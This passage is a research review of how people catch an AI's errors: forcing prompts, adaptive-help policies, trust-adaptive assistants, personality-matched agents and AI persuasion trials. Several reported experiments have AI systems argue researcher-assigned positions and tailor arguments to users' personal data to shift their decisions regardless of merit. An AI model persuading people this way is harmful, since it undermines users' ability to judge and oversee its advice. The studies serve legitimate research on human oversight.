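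- an "assumptions" prompt, which asked what the AI had taken for granted in a step of its plan
- a "what-if" prompt, which asked them to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed
- both prompts, one after the other
- no prompt, only a button to proceed

Participants then wrote feedback on the work, and the researchers checked whether it identified the error.

People who got both prompts rated them more helpful than people who got either prompt alone. But over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt by itself, which also took less mental effort than the combination. Over-reliance was highest with the what-if prompt, even higher than with no prompt.

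Of these differences in over-reliance, only the one between the assumptions and what-if prompts was statistically significant. Ghosh and colleagues did not show that the assumptions prompt was better than no prompt or the combination, though they call it the most effective. The groups were probably too small to show this. The assumptions group made 135 judgements of faulty plans and the group without a prompt made 180, so the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it was at least about 16 points.

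The experiment also measured need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking, but the results for these traits are hard to interpret. In the regression, more open-minded people gave less accurate feedback. The assumptions prompt also appears worse than no prompt in that regression, although it had the highest raw accuracy of the four. Both results would make sense if the outcome had been coded in reverse, in which case open-mindedness would predict more accurate feedback.

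Each person in the online experiment saw only one treatment, so the helpfulness ratings do not show what people would choose if they could compare. In separate interviews, 12 people tried each single prompt and the version without one. Six preferred the assumptions prompt, which had the least over-reliance in the main experiment. Four preferred the what-if prompt and one preferred no prompt. So users sometimes choose well, though 12 people is a very small sample.

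The meal experiment gives a stronger reason for caution, because participants caught the AI's errors most often with the designs they trusted and preferred least. People with a high need for cognition would have been the most likely to switch cognitive forcing off if allowed, even though it raised their catch rate by 21 points.

Users have trouble judging these aids because they notice the extra effort but usually not the errors they miss. A robot-plan reviewer who passes an unsafe plan may never learn of the mistake, so the assistant she used will seem quick and reliable to her. The people who ranked Lusk and Kersnick's reports had an easier job because they had to predict which report would be hard to use, not which would help them notice that the report was wrong.

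A company can still let reviewers choose between aids that have similar catch rates in tests, such as two layouts of the same prompt. Before letting reviewers turn off a check, the company should show them how many planted errors they catch with and without it. Forcing an unpopular aid on everyone may lead people to stop using the system. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision substantially, and using both the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition to help predict which cases those are.

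## Experiments that adapt the amount and timing of AI help to the user

Several research teams have tested tailoring with assistants that change how much help a person gets, or when it arrives, based on a questionnaire score, recent behaviour or reported trust. Tailored help raised joint accuracy for some users. In the two most detailed studies, however, the assistant also had information on when its advice was wrong, and much of the gain seems to come from that information.

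### Learning which help to give

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to choose which kind of help to give. In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards what to do in each situation. A complete rule for making such choices is called a policy.

Participants read about a fictional person and picked the better of two exercise sets for that person. One, Daniel, is an obese 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. Pilates, tai chi and yoga suit him better than running, dancing and rope skipping, which would not make him more flexible. An exercise scientist on the team decided the right answers. A simulated AI suggested the right set on 71% to 75% of questions, depending on the study, and explained each suggestion with one fact, such as that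 pilates supports flexibility. When it suggested the wrong set, the fact was true but irrelevant.

For each question, the software could give one of four kinds of help:

- no help
- the explanation without the suggestion
- the suggestion with the explanation
- a button that revealed both on demand

It chose according to five things:

- whether the person's need for cognition was high or low
- which of four considerations decided the question (the person's goal, exercise intensity, a medical condition or safety)
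- whether the AI's suggestion was right
- how well the person had done on earlier questions about the same consideration
- how well the person had done on three opening questions without help

One of these has four possible values and the others have two each, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 situations. A real AI can only estimate whether its suggestion is right, but the researchers gave the software the true answer, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

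The software earned a reward for each question:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise. The second term, *d*, is 1 if the person later answers a test question about the same consideration correctly without help. The weight λ sets how much learning counts compared with immediate accuracy.

To collect data, the researchers had 142 people answer 24 questions each with help chosen largely at random, plus nine test questions without help. They then used Q-learning, a standard method that scores every kind of help in every situation. Each recorded answer adjusts a score slightly:

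Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) estimates the reward from giving help *a* in situation *s*. The step size α controls how far one answer moves the estimate, *s′* is the situation at the next question, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The finished policy gives whichever help has the highest estimated reward.

For a policy tuned to accuracy, Buçinca and colleagues set both λ and γ to 0, which reduces the formula to averaging. If people in some situation got 4 of 10 questions right with a suggestion and 6 of 10 without help, the policy gives no help in that situation. For a policy tuned to learning, they set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99, so only the later unaided answers earned a reward.

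The 64 situations and four kinds of help make 256 combinations, and the median combination had only nine recorded answers. With nine answers, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 15 points, and the difference between two kinds of help has a standard error of about 22 points. Large effects, such as the harm from wrong advice, could still show up in the data, but many of the policy's finer distinctions between users are probably due to chance.

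### What the accuracy policy adapted to

Each need-for-cognition group had 16 situations in which the AI was right and 16 in which it was wrong. The accuracy policy chose the following help:

| Help chosen | High need for cognition, AI right | Low need for cognition, AI right | High need for cognition, AI wrong | Low need for cognition, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion with explanation | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
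| Explanation alone | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| No help, or help on demand | 2 | 2 | 13 | 12 |

The choice of help depended heavily on whether the AI was right and very little on the user's need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, people with a high need for cognition usually got no help, while people with a low need got no help in six situations and the button in another six. But during data collection, low scorers clicked the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for high scorers, so giving low scorers the button was close to giving them no help.

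To check whether the two groups' policies differed by more than chance, the researchers shuffled the need-for-cognition labels 1,000 times and learned new policies each time. For the accuracy policies, about 10% of the shuffles produced a larger difference than the real labels did, so the evidence that the groups need different help is weak. For the learning policies, only 0.2% did. The learning policies gave low scorers the explanation alone in half of their situations, and gave high scorers the suggestion with the explanation in just over half of theirs.

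### Higher accuracy, but little extra learning

Two new groups, of 316 and then 964 people, tested the policies. Everyone who received an optimised policy got the version for their own level of need for cognition. The table gives accuracy with help, followed by the score on the later unaided test.

| | First test, high need for cognition | First test, low need for cognition | Second test, high need for cognition | Second test, low need for cognition |
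|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75%, 61% | 70%, 56% | 75%, 63% | 77%, 62% |
| Learning policy | 66%, 61% | 68%, 66% | 67%, 60% | 68%, 62% |
| Policy for both aims | – | – | 72%, 64% | 73%, 62% |
| Always suggestion and explanation | 67%, 63% | 65%, 64% | 69%, 63% | 67%, 58% |
| Always explanation alone | – | – | 69%, 62% | 70%, 66% |
| Random help | – | – | 68%, 65% | 68%, 62% |

The accuracy policy beat every fixed or random design in both groups and both tests. The AI alone answered 71% of questions correctly in the first test and 73% in the second. High scorers achieved complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI together outperformed either alone, in the first test, and low scorers achieved it in the second.

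The results for learning are much weaker. Only the learning policy clearly treated people with high and low need for cognition differently, but this did not reliably help them learn more. In the first test, low scorers learned more with it than with the accuracy policy, but not clearly more than people who always saw the suggestion and explanation. In the second test, the learning policy had no significant advantage over any other design for either group.

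Buçinca and colleagues do not report a catch rate for the optimised policies. They do report over-reliance in the second test for two designs that never changed, which gives these catch rates:

| Catch rate | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Always suggestion and explanation | 44% | 41% |
| Always explanation alone | 33% | 24% |

Low scorers learned significantly more from explanations alone (66% on the unaided test, compared with 58%) but caught significantly fewer of the AI's errors. This is direct evidence that help can teach people about a subject while making them worse at noticing mistakes. The low scorers may have thought about the explanations and found them plausible. The explanations themselves may also have contributed, since a favourable fact about one exercise set can read like a recommendation.

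### Using probe questions to find over-reliers

*Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) measured over-reliance directly by planting AI errors in probe questions, instead of sorting people by questionnaire.

Participants played doctors treating aliens for 20 minutes. For each alien, they had to work through logical rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best medicine 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.7. Its advice could appear before the participant answered, after a first answer that the participant could then revise, or not at all.

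In the first experiment, with 147 people, Swaroop and colleagues called the half who most often accepted flawed advice "overreliers". Easy puzzles with wrong advice were better than hard ones at identifying overreliers, because many people accept wrong advice on a hard puzzle. The best test was an easy puzzle with advice shown after the person gave a first answer. Two of these puzzles predicted which half a person belonged to with 92% accuracy. Adding response times, the general rate of following the AI, or personality scores did not improve the prediction.

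The 92% figure probably comes from about 37 people, because each participant saw only one of four types of probe. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 97%. The researchers also seem to have included the probes when they decided who counted as an over-relier, which would make the prediction look more accurate than it was. Two probes are far too few to measure an individual's catch rate, since the standard error would be 35 percentage points for someone who catches half of all errors.

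Over-reliers had a significantly lower need for cognition in the first experiment but not in the second, which had 526 people. In the second experiment, they scored lower on actively open-minded thinking, which the first had not measured.

Probes also take time. Participants needed about six minutes to reach the second one because the researchers mixed the probes with ordinary puzzles. In a hospital, doctors might recognise a fake patient used as a probe and check that case with unusual care.

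### Matched and mismatched help

Swaroop and colleagues used data from an earlier study to choose the best help for over-reliers and for everyone else, here called careful users:

| AI's advice | Puzzle | Help for over-reliers | Help for careful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best or second-best | Easy | Advice first | Advice after a first answer |
| Best or second-best | Hard | Advice first | Advice first |
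| Wrong | Easy | No advice | Advice first |
| Wrong | Hard | No advice | Advice first |

The main difference is that only careful users, not over-reliers, are shown wrong advice. The reasoning was that careful users can quickly check a wrong answer, and that doing so may complete part of the puzzle.

In the second experiment, participants received random help until they had answered two probes. The software then classified them and gave them one of four policies: the one for their own group, the one for the other group, advice first on every puzzle, or random help throughout. The scores below are relative to the AI's score, so 0 means the person did as well as the AI.

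| Policy | Everyone | Over-reliers | Careful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Mismatched | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| Always advice first | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| Random | 0.00 | −0.10 | +0.09 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with their own policy than with any of the others. Careful users did about equally well with all four, and the differences between policies were not significant for all users combined either.

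The mismatched policy makes this experiment especially useful, because it shows how each group does with the help meant for the other. Buçinca and colleagues had no such comparison in the exercise study. Rearranging the scores gives a test for a crossover interaction:

| | Policy that withholds wrong advice | Policy that shows wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliers | **+0.03** | −0.03 |
| Careful users | +0.08 | **+0.05** |

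Bold marks the matched policy. Both groups scored higher with the policy that withholds wrong advice, so there is no crossover. Giving everyone that policy would have produced an average of about +0.06, compared with +0.04 for matching. The difference among careful users could be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that these users benefit from seeing wrong advice.

Careful users were also faster with the mismatched policy, taking 40 seconds per puzzle instead of 51, and rated its advice as significantly more helpful. The experiment is good evidence for protecting over-reliers from advice known to be wrong, but it does not show that anyone needs to identify them first.

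### How much comes from withholding wrong advice

The same objection applies to the exercise study, though it is harder to test there because the study had no mismatched policy. A rough calculation gives some idea of whether it holds. In the second test, people with a low need for cognition who always saw the AI's suggestion answered 67% of questions correctly and caught 41% of the AI's errors. The AI was right 73% of the time, so they must have answered correctly on about 77% of the questions it got right.

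Now suppose the AI says nothing whenever it is wrong and otherwise behaves as before. High scorers in the first test were right on 59% of questions without help. If about 60% is a fair estimate for everyone, joint accuracy becomes

0.733 × 0.77 + 0.267 × 0.60 ≈ 72%

Withholding wrong suggestions would thus account for about 5 of the 10 points that low scorers gained from the accuracy policy, and about 4 of the 6 points that high scorers gained. These figures are approximate, but a design that ignored the user's personality could plausibly have produced much of the improvement.

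The rest of the gain may not come from tailoring either. The accuracy policy usually hid wrong suggestions, so the ones people saw were unusually reliable, and people may have learned to follow them more often. In the first test, high scorers trusted the AI more under this policy than when they always saw its suggestion, but in the second test, trust did not differ significantly between policies.

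Testing this would require a policy that adapts to whether the AI is right but does not use need for cognition or past performance. Buçinca and colleagues computed policies without the two measures of the user's knowledge. These policies more often gave either no help or the full suggestion. Because of the cost, the team did not test them on people.

The claim of complementarity is also complicated by the software having information about whether its suggestions were wrong. Because there were only two options, it could have used that information to recommend the other set of exercises whenever a suggestion was wrong, and been right every time. People therefore outperformed the suggestions the AI gave, but not what the system could have achieved with the information it had.

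A real assistant can only estimate whether its suggestions are wrong. By the figures above, withholding a suggestion raises the user's accuracy by about 18 points if the suggestion is wrong and lowers it by about 17 points if it is right, so withholding helps only if at least half of the withheld suggestions are wrong. If the AI withholds 60% of its wrong suggestions and 20% of its right ones, slightly more than half of the withheld suggestions are wrong, and joint accuracy hardly changes.

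In a two-option task, if an AI's low-confidence answers were wrong more than half the time, it would do better to give the other option than to withhold its answer. Withholding makes more sense when there are many possible answers, as in the alien puzzles, because ruling out one answer still leaves several others.

Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, reports that the exercise study has been published in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* and connects it to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which assume that a human decision-maker will reduce an algorithm's errors. Filtering out advice that the AI rates as probably wrong can reduce errors, but it removes them before the user has to catch them. Human checking matters most for the errors that remain, because the AI has not identified them as likely mistakes.

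A filter could make people worse at catching the errors it lets through. In the alien experiment, careful users accepted 61% of second-best recommendations with the withholding policy and 51% with their own policy. The difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible that people who rarely see bad advice become less inclined to look for something better.

The robot-plan reviewer's assistant can hide a doubtful verdict, but she still has to judge the plan. If the same AI wrote the plan, hiding the verdict leaves her with the original error and less information.

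### Careful users who became less careful

The policy for careful users relies on them staying careful, but Swaroop and colleagues found signs in the second half of each session that they may not. In the second experiment, careful users accepted 41% of wrong recommendations with the matched policy, compared with 18% with random help. The standard errors are about 5 and 4 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. A user who accepts a wrong recommendation can't give a right answer, so careful users' catch rate was at most 59% with the matched policy.

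Timing may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The matched policy always showed wrong advice before the person answered, while random help often showed it afterward, which is a form of cognitive forcing. In the first experiment, however, everyone received random help for ten minutes before switching to a policy. Careful users then accepted 22% of wrong recommendations with every policy, including the one that always showed advice before they answered.

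Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the early minutes teach people a strategy. After ten minutes of varied help, careful users had learned to check whether a recommendation was valid. They accepted few wrong medicines but many second-best ones, which pass that check. When the software switched to the matched policy after about six minutes, their strategies varied more. Some checked the advice, some ignored it, and some accepted it whether or not it was valid.

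This analysis was exploratory, and part of it compares two experiments that classified careful users differently, so a new experiment should test the finding. If it held up, it would be a serious problem for tailoring, because a system that classified a reviewer as careful and gave her help designed for careful reviewers would make her less careful. This would be hard to see in the matched policy's average score, since careful users still scored 5 points above the AI.

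A company could guard against the problem by continuing to use probe questions after changing a reviewer's assistant. It could also start with a period in which advice sometimes comes late or not at all. The alien experiments suggest that ten minutes was enough to establish a checking habit and six was not, but those times come from one set of puzzles and may be quite different for other work.

### Adapting to trust

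*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) avoided the problem of withheld advice. Its assistant responded to the user's current trust in it, without using knowledge of whether its answer was right.

Each participant answered 30 questions. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed simulated patients. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final choice, and learned who had been right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

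Trust predicted what people did next. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at other times. When it was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried opposite kinds of help:

- When trust was below 5, the assistant gave reasons for its answer.
- When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong.

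Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta, with 30 people in each group. These results cover only questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

| | Ordinary assistant | Trust-adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
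| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

The experiments with a simulated AI gave similar results. Some groups in these experiments saw the extra reasons on every question, and they generally did worse than people who saw them only when trust was low or high. In one experiment, constant warnings were worse than no warnings when trust was high. These comparisons are better evidence for adapting the timing of help than the exercise study, because the comparison groups received the same kind of help without the adaptation.

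A simpler intervention made people wait ten seconds before accepting advice when their trust was high, which reduced over-reliance. Showing a ten-second "AI is thinking" message when trust was low did not reduce mistaken rejections. No group had to wait on every question, so the experiment cannot show whether tying the pauses to trust made them more effective.

These results warrant caution, partly because the groups had only 20 to 30 people. The clearest gains came when trust was low or high, but the assistant's behaviour could have affected who reached those moments, so the people compared may have differed. Participants also learned the right answer immediately, which a reviewer of robot plans often would not.

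The greatest practical obstacle is measuring trust without asking users about it after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from records of who had been right and how confident the AI had been. Their methods scored at most 0.5 at detecting moments of high or low trust, where a score of 1 means finding every such moment without false alarms.

The trust ratings measure a temporary state, not how a person thinks, so the same doctor could receive supporting reasons in the morning and warnings in the afternoon. This may be why adaptation worked better here than in studies that sorted people by need for cognition.

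### Adapting to self-confidence

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, adapted help to whether people overestimated their own accuracy. Participants guessed whether people described in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year and said how confident they were. Cau and Spano classed participants as overconfident if their average confidence was more than 5 percentage points above their accuracy, underconfident if it was more than 5 points below, and well calibrated otherwise.

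In the first study, 116 of the 128 participants were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident. If the best help depended only on this classification, tailoring would help little, because giving everyone the version for overconfident people would be wrong for only about 9% of participants.

A second study, with 159 people, compared no AI, a personalised AI, and an AI that gave everyone advice after their first answer. Compared with no AI, both versions improved accuracy, but only the non-personalised one also brought people's confidence significantly closer to their accuracy. Cau and Spano attribute the improvements to people copying the AI's answers and confidence rather than critically assessing its advice. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 questions (75%), while people in the first study were right on about 61%, so people could score higher by copying it.

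In one form of help in the personalised version, the user and the AI each gave an answer, and the system adopted whichever answer was given with more confidence. This may improve joint accuracy when confidence is well calibrated, but it isn't human oversight, because the user can't reject the AI's answer.

### Learning from each user's results

Umang Bhatt and colleagues developed a system that adapts decision support to each user without anyone having to decide in advance which trait matters. According to Srinivasan and Thomason, it uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different options and gradually favours those that have worked best in similar circumstances. The algorithm chooses between forms of decision support based on how the same user did with each one before.

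This approach could find useful differences between people that no questionnaire measures. But it assumes that a person will keep responding to each form of support in the same way. Srinivasan and Thomason object that earlier experiences change a user's trust and therefore how she uses later advice. The alien experiments support this objection, because careful users treated wrong advice differently depending on the help they had received in the first few minutes.

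The algorithm also needs feedback on whether past decisions were right. In the exercise and alien studies, the researchers knew every answer. In ordinary work, the outcome may not be known for weeks, if ever, and mistakes that both the user and the AI missed are the least likely to be discovered. If the company counts these mistakes as successes, the algorithm will learn to favour the kind of help they occur with most often.

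## Experiments that match an AI's manner, personality or arguments to the user

An assistant can give everyone the same amount of help at the same moments and still adapt how it speaks, explains or argues. Commercial chatbots already adapt in these ways. ChatGPT, for example, lets users choose its personality and can remember details about them. In randomised trials, such changes have affected the quality of the work people do with an AI and how readily they accept its arguments. But the trials rarely include advice that is known to be wrong, so they are better evidence of whether people accept an AI's advice than of how well they oversee it.

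### Pairing people with AI personalities

*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports the largest trial of matched personalities. It used the "Big Five", the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. 1,258 people in the US answered a ten-item questionnaire about these traits, and each then worked with an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly set each of the agent's five traits to high or low by describing that personality in its instructions.

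Each pair had 40 minutes to make display ads for a think tank's year-end report. The person and the agent could both chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad. Another 1,168 people rated the 7,266 ads from 1 to 7 on the text, the image and how likely the rater was to click.

Five human traits and five AI traits make 25 possible pairings. For each one, Ju and Aral estimated how the effect of a high AI trait depends on the person's score. With the person's other traits held constant,

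effect of a high AI trait on ad quality = β₀ + β₁*T*

Here *T* is the person's score, from 0 to 1, and β₁ measures the pairing. The three largest pairing effects on overall quality were all harmful:

| Person | AI agent | Pairing effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | −0.39 |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | −0.29 |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | −0.26 |

Extraverted people wrote better text with extraverted agents, and conscientious people with conscientious agents. Open people also wrote better text with conscientious agents, though the traits differ. Ju and Aral conclude that neither similarity nor contrast explains the results, and that they could not have fully predicted the good and bad pairings in advance.

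The effects are smaller than they look, because β₁ is the difference between people at opposite ends of a trait scale. For two people whose extraversion scores were 0.3 apart, a conscientious agent's effect on their ads would differ by only about 0.12 standard deviations.

An interaction between user and agent personality also does not necessarily mean that the best agent differs between users. On average, conscientious agents lowered text quality and extraverted agents raised it, so a company could give everyone an extraverted agent that is low in conscientiousness. Ju and Aral did not test whether matching agents to users would do better than giving everyone that same agent. They co-founded a company that sells AI personalisation services.

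The researchers ran 1,152 of the ads on the social network X, where ads with better text got more clicks. From this they estimate that the largest pairing effect amounts to about 2.7% in click-through rate. They calculated that figure by multiplying two separate estimates and did not measure the difference between pairings directly.

No catch rate can be calculated from the trial, because an ad has no right answer and the agents did not give deliberately wrong advice. The chat logs do offer a clue about how much the agents checked the people they worked with. In the three worst pairings, the agent questioned the person slightly less and took direction slightly more. This may partly explain why those ads were worse, since an agreeable partner is less likely to object to a weak idea.

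Participants may not have noticed when a pairing was bad. After correction for the number of tests, no single pairing had a statistically significant effect on their teamwork ratings, although the trial could have missed small effects. Someone who chooses an AI personality by how good the collaboration feels might therefore choose badly.

### Explanations for students who skip them

Tailoring can also counteract a user's habits. Cristina Conati and her colleagues built a tutoring system that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, puzzles where every choice must follow a set of rules. The system gives students hints based on how they use it and can explain why it gave each one. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), the team found that students with a low need for cognition paid less attention to these explanations. The explanations improved learning for students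 low in conscientiousness, but not for highly conscientious ones.

Students who are low in both traits may therefore skip explanations that would help them. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, tried to change this without altering the content of the explanations. In the personalised version, the first of six explanation pages opened automatically beside each hint. If a student tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, the system displayed a message about the value of reading it and a prompt to confirm that they still wanted to leave. The 27-second limit was the median time that students with a high need for cognition had spent on the explanations in the earlier study.

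The team recruited 39 people who scored low on both traits. Three of them received no hints, which left 20 people with the personalised version and 16 with the standard one. The averages below exclude a few outliers and people with missing eye-tracking data.

| | Standard version | Personalised version |
|---|---|---|
| Looked beyond the first explanation page | 3 of 16 | 14 of 20 |
| Time spent looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
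| Share of the possible improvement in test score achieved | 20% | 70% |

People with the personalised version also said they understood the hints better. The automatic opening probably accounts for most of the extra attention, because seven of the ten people who saw the box dismissed it. People with the personalised version rated the explanations as somewhat more confusing and distracting, but these differences were not statistically significant.

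The result for attention is convincing, but the effect on learning is surprisingly large, at 2.88 standard deviations. That is more than five times the benefit novices get from high support in the meta-analysis of teaching experiments. The pages explain how the system chose a hint, not how the algorithm works, so they could help mainly by persuading students to take the hints seriously. The two people who read by far the most explanations in the standard group learned very little. A larger study should repeat the test before anyone relies on the size of this effect.

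The study also cannot show that the explanations needed to be personalised. Nobody with high scores took part, so Bahel and colleagues could not test whether the effect reverses for high scorers, and opening the page automatically might help everyone. The earlier result for conscientiousness gives some reason to doubt that it would, but in that case students opened the explanations themselves.

Bahel and his co-authors did not plant wrong hints, and their test measured knowledge of the algorithm, so the study does not show how often students would catch a wrong hint. More attention could help students notice a bad hint. It could also make them more willing to follow it, since students in the earlier study who opened the explanations reported more trust in the hints.

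### Arguments built from personal data

Persuasion experiments test more directly whether people accept an argument more readily when an AI tailors it to them. The best-known is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated social and political questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

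The table compares the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent's side after the debate. The reference group debated a human who had no personal data about them.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

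The 81.2% figure combines two differences, because this opponent was an AI and also had personal data. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4. The original article reported that the personalised version was significantly more persuasive (P = 0.04). In a September 2026 *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues replaced that result because of a calculation error. The corrected difference is +48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The experiment therefore shows that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents, but not that personalisation was the reason.

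A far larger project, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, did isolate personalisation. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK took part, and 19 language models tried to change opinions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers personalised the AI in three ways:

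- they put the person's initial opinion and reasons for it in the AI's instructions
- they trained models on conversations that included personal data
- they used a second model, which also had personal data, to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive

Without personalisation, a conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of that effect, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. Telling the AI to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

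After the correction, these two studies no longer conflict much. The striking result in the debate experiment came from comparing GPT-4 with humans, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised AI with ordinary AI. Each GPT-4 group in the debates had only 150 people, too few to detect or rule out an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

The format may also matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. An AI with so little space may gain more from choosing the argument that best fits its opponent than an AI that can present many facts in a longer conversation. Neither study tested this explanation.

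Other findings are mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report that tailoring political messages to people's demographics did not make the messages more persuasive, though they expect that other models or methods might succeed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a small gain in perceived persuasiveness when political ads matched readers' personality traits. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its sample that explicitly used personalisation.

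None of these experiments measured how often participants caught the AI's errors. Most of the debate topics were matters of opinion, so changing one's mind was not necessarily a mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues did check the AI's factual claims, but they measured changes of opinion, not whether participants noticed the false claims. They found that the methods that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

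### Separating manner from argument

Two trials from 2026 are closer to ordinary use of an assistant, because the AI advised people on a decision. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI, and then ranked them again. The AI argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the researchers had assigned in advance regardless of its merit or the participant's view.

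They varied two kinds of tailoring independently. For some participants, the AI matched its tone, punctuation, hedging and reply length to their Big Five scores. For some, it connected its arguments to their values and circumstances, such as their age, job, income and household.

| | Without matched manner | With matched manner | Without tailored arguments | With tailored arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
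| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Rated the AI's ranking as right (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Tailored arguments moved people towards the AI's ranking without making them rate the AI as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy. A company that monitored only users' opinions of its assistant would have missed the effect. Participants noticed that the AI had influenced them, but this did not prevent the influence.

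The tailoring made the AI's case seem more relevant without making its recommendation any more suitable. People may have good reason to respond to arguments about their own circumstances, since a good investment for a 30-year-old may not suit a retired person, but the AI would have used those circumstances to support whichever ranking it had been assigned.

The evidence is less clear on how much people's willingness to invest changed. People rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and the difference between how far their ratings moved for the AI's first choice and for its last was almost the same with tailored arguments (27.6 points) as without them (27.4 points). So the tailoring changed how people ranked the companies, but not how strongly they said they would invest in them.

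After correction for multiple tests, matching the AI's manner to the user had no significant effect on how many people changed their ranking. This was a weaker test than tailoring its arguments, because participants barely noticed the change in manner. Their ratings of how well the AI's communication suited them rose by only half a point out of seven, while tailoring its arguments raised ratings of how well its recommendations fitted their situation by more than two points.

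In the other trial, personal references had the opposite effect. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should approve a budget for the risks of a flood-barrier project. Experts recommended approval, and an AI then gave everyone the same counterarguments. In some conversations it explained them with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and in some it was also warm, with praise and emojis.

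The plain, neutral AI reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either personal analogies or warmth made this reduction about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale. With both, the reduction was about as large as with the plain version. Among people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between versions.

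The type of personal information may explain why the two trials disagree. Someone's income and age are relevant to an investment, but a hobby isn't relevant to a flood budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments by making the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the project. That would fit Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI persuades best when it provides plenty of information. If so, relating an explanation to a user's interests may influence her less than showing how a recommendation affects her life.

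Neither trial measured how often people caught the AI's mistakes, and the researchers deliberately chose decisions without a right answer. The trials do show that people can defer to an AI for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. Yazan and colleagues add that researchers have rarely studied how personalisation affects reliance, except for personalised explanations intended to reduce reliance.

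### Adding wrong advice

If people accept a tailored argument more often, joint accuracy can rise while the catch rate falls. Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no items without help, an AI is right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The person keeps every answer on which the two agree and switches to the AI's answer in a share *s* of disagreements. Then

accuracy when the AI is right = 0.70 + 0.30*s*

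catch rate = 0.70(1 − *s*)

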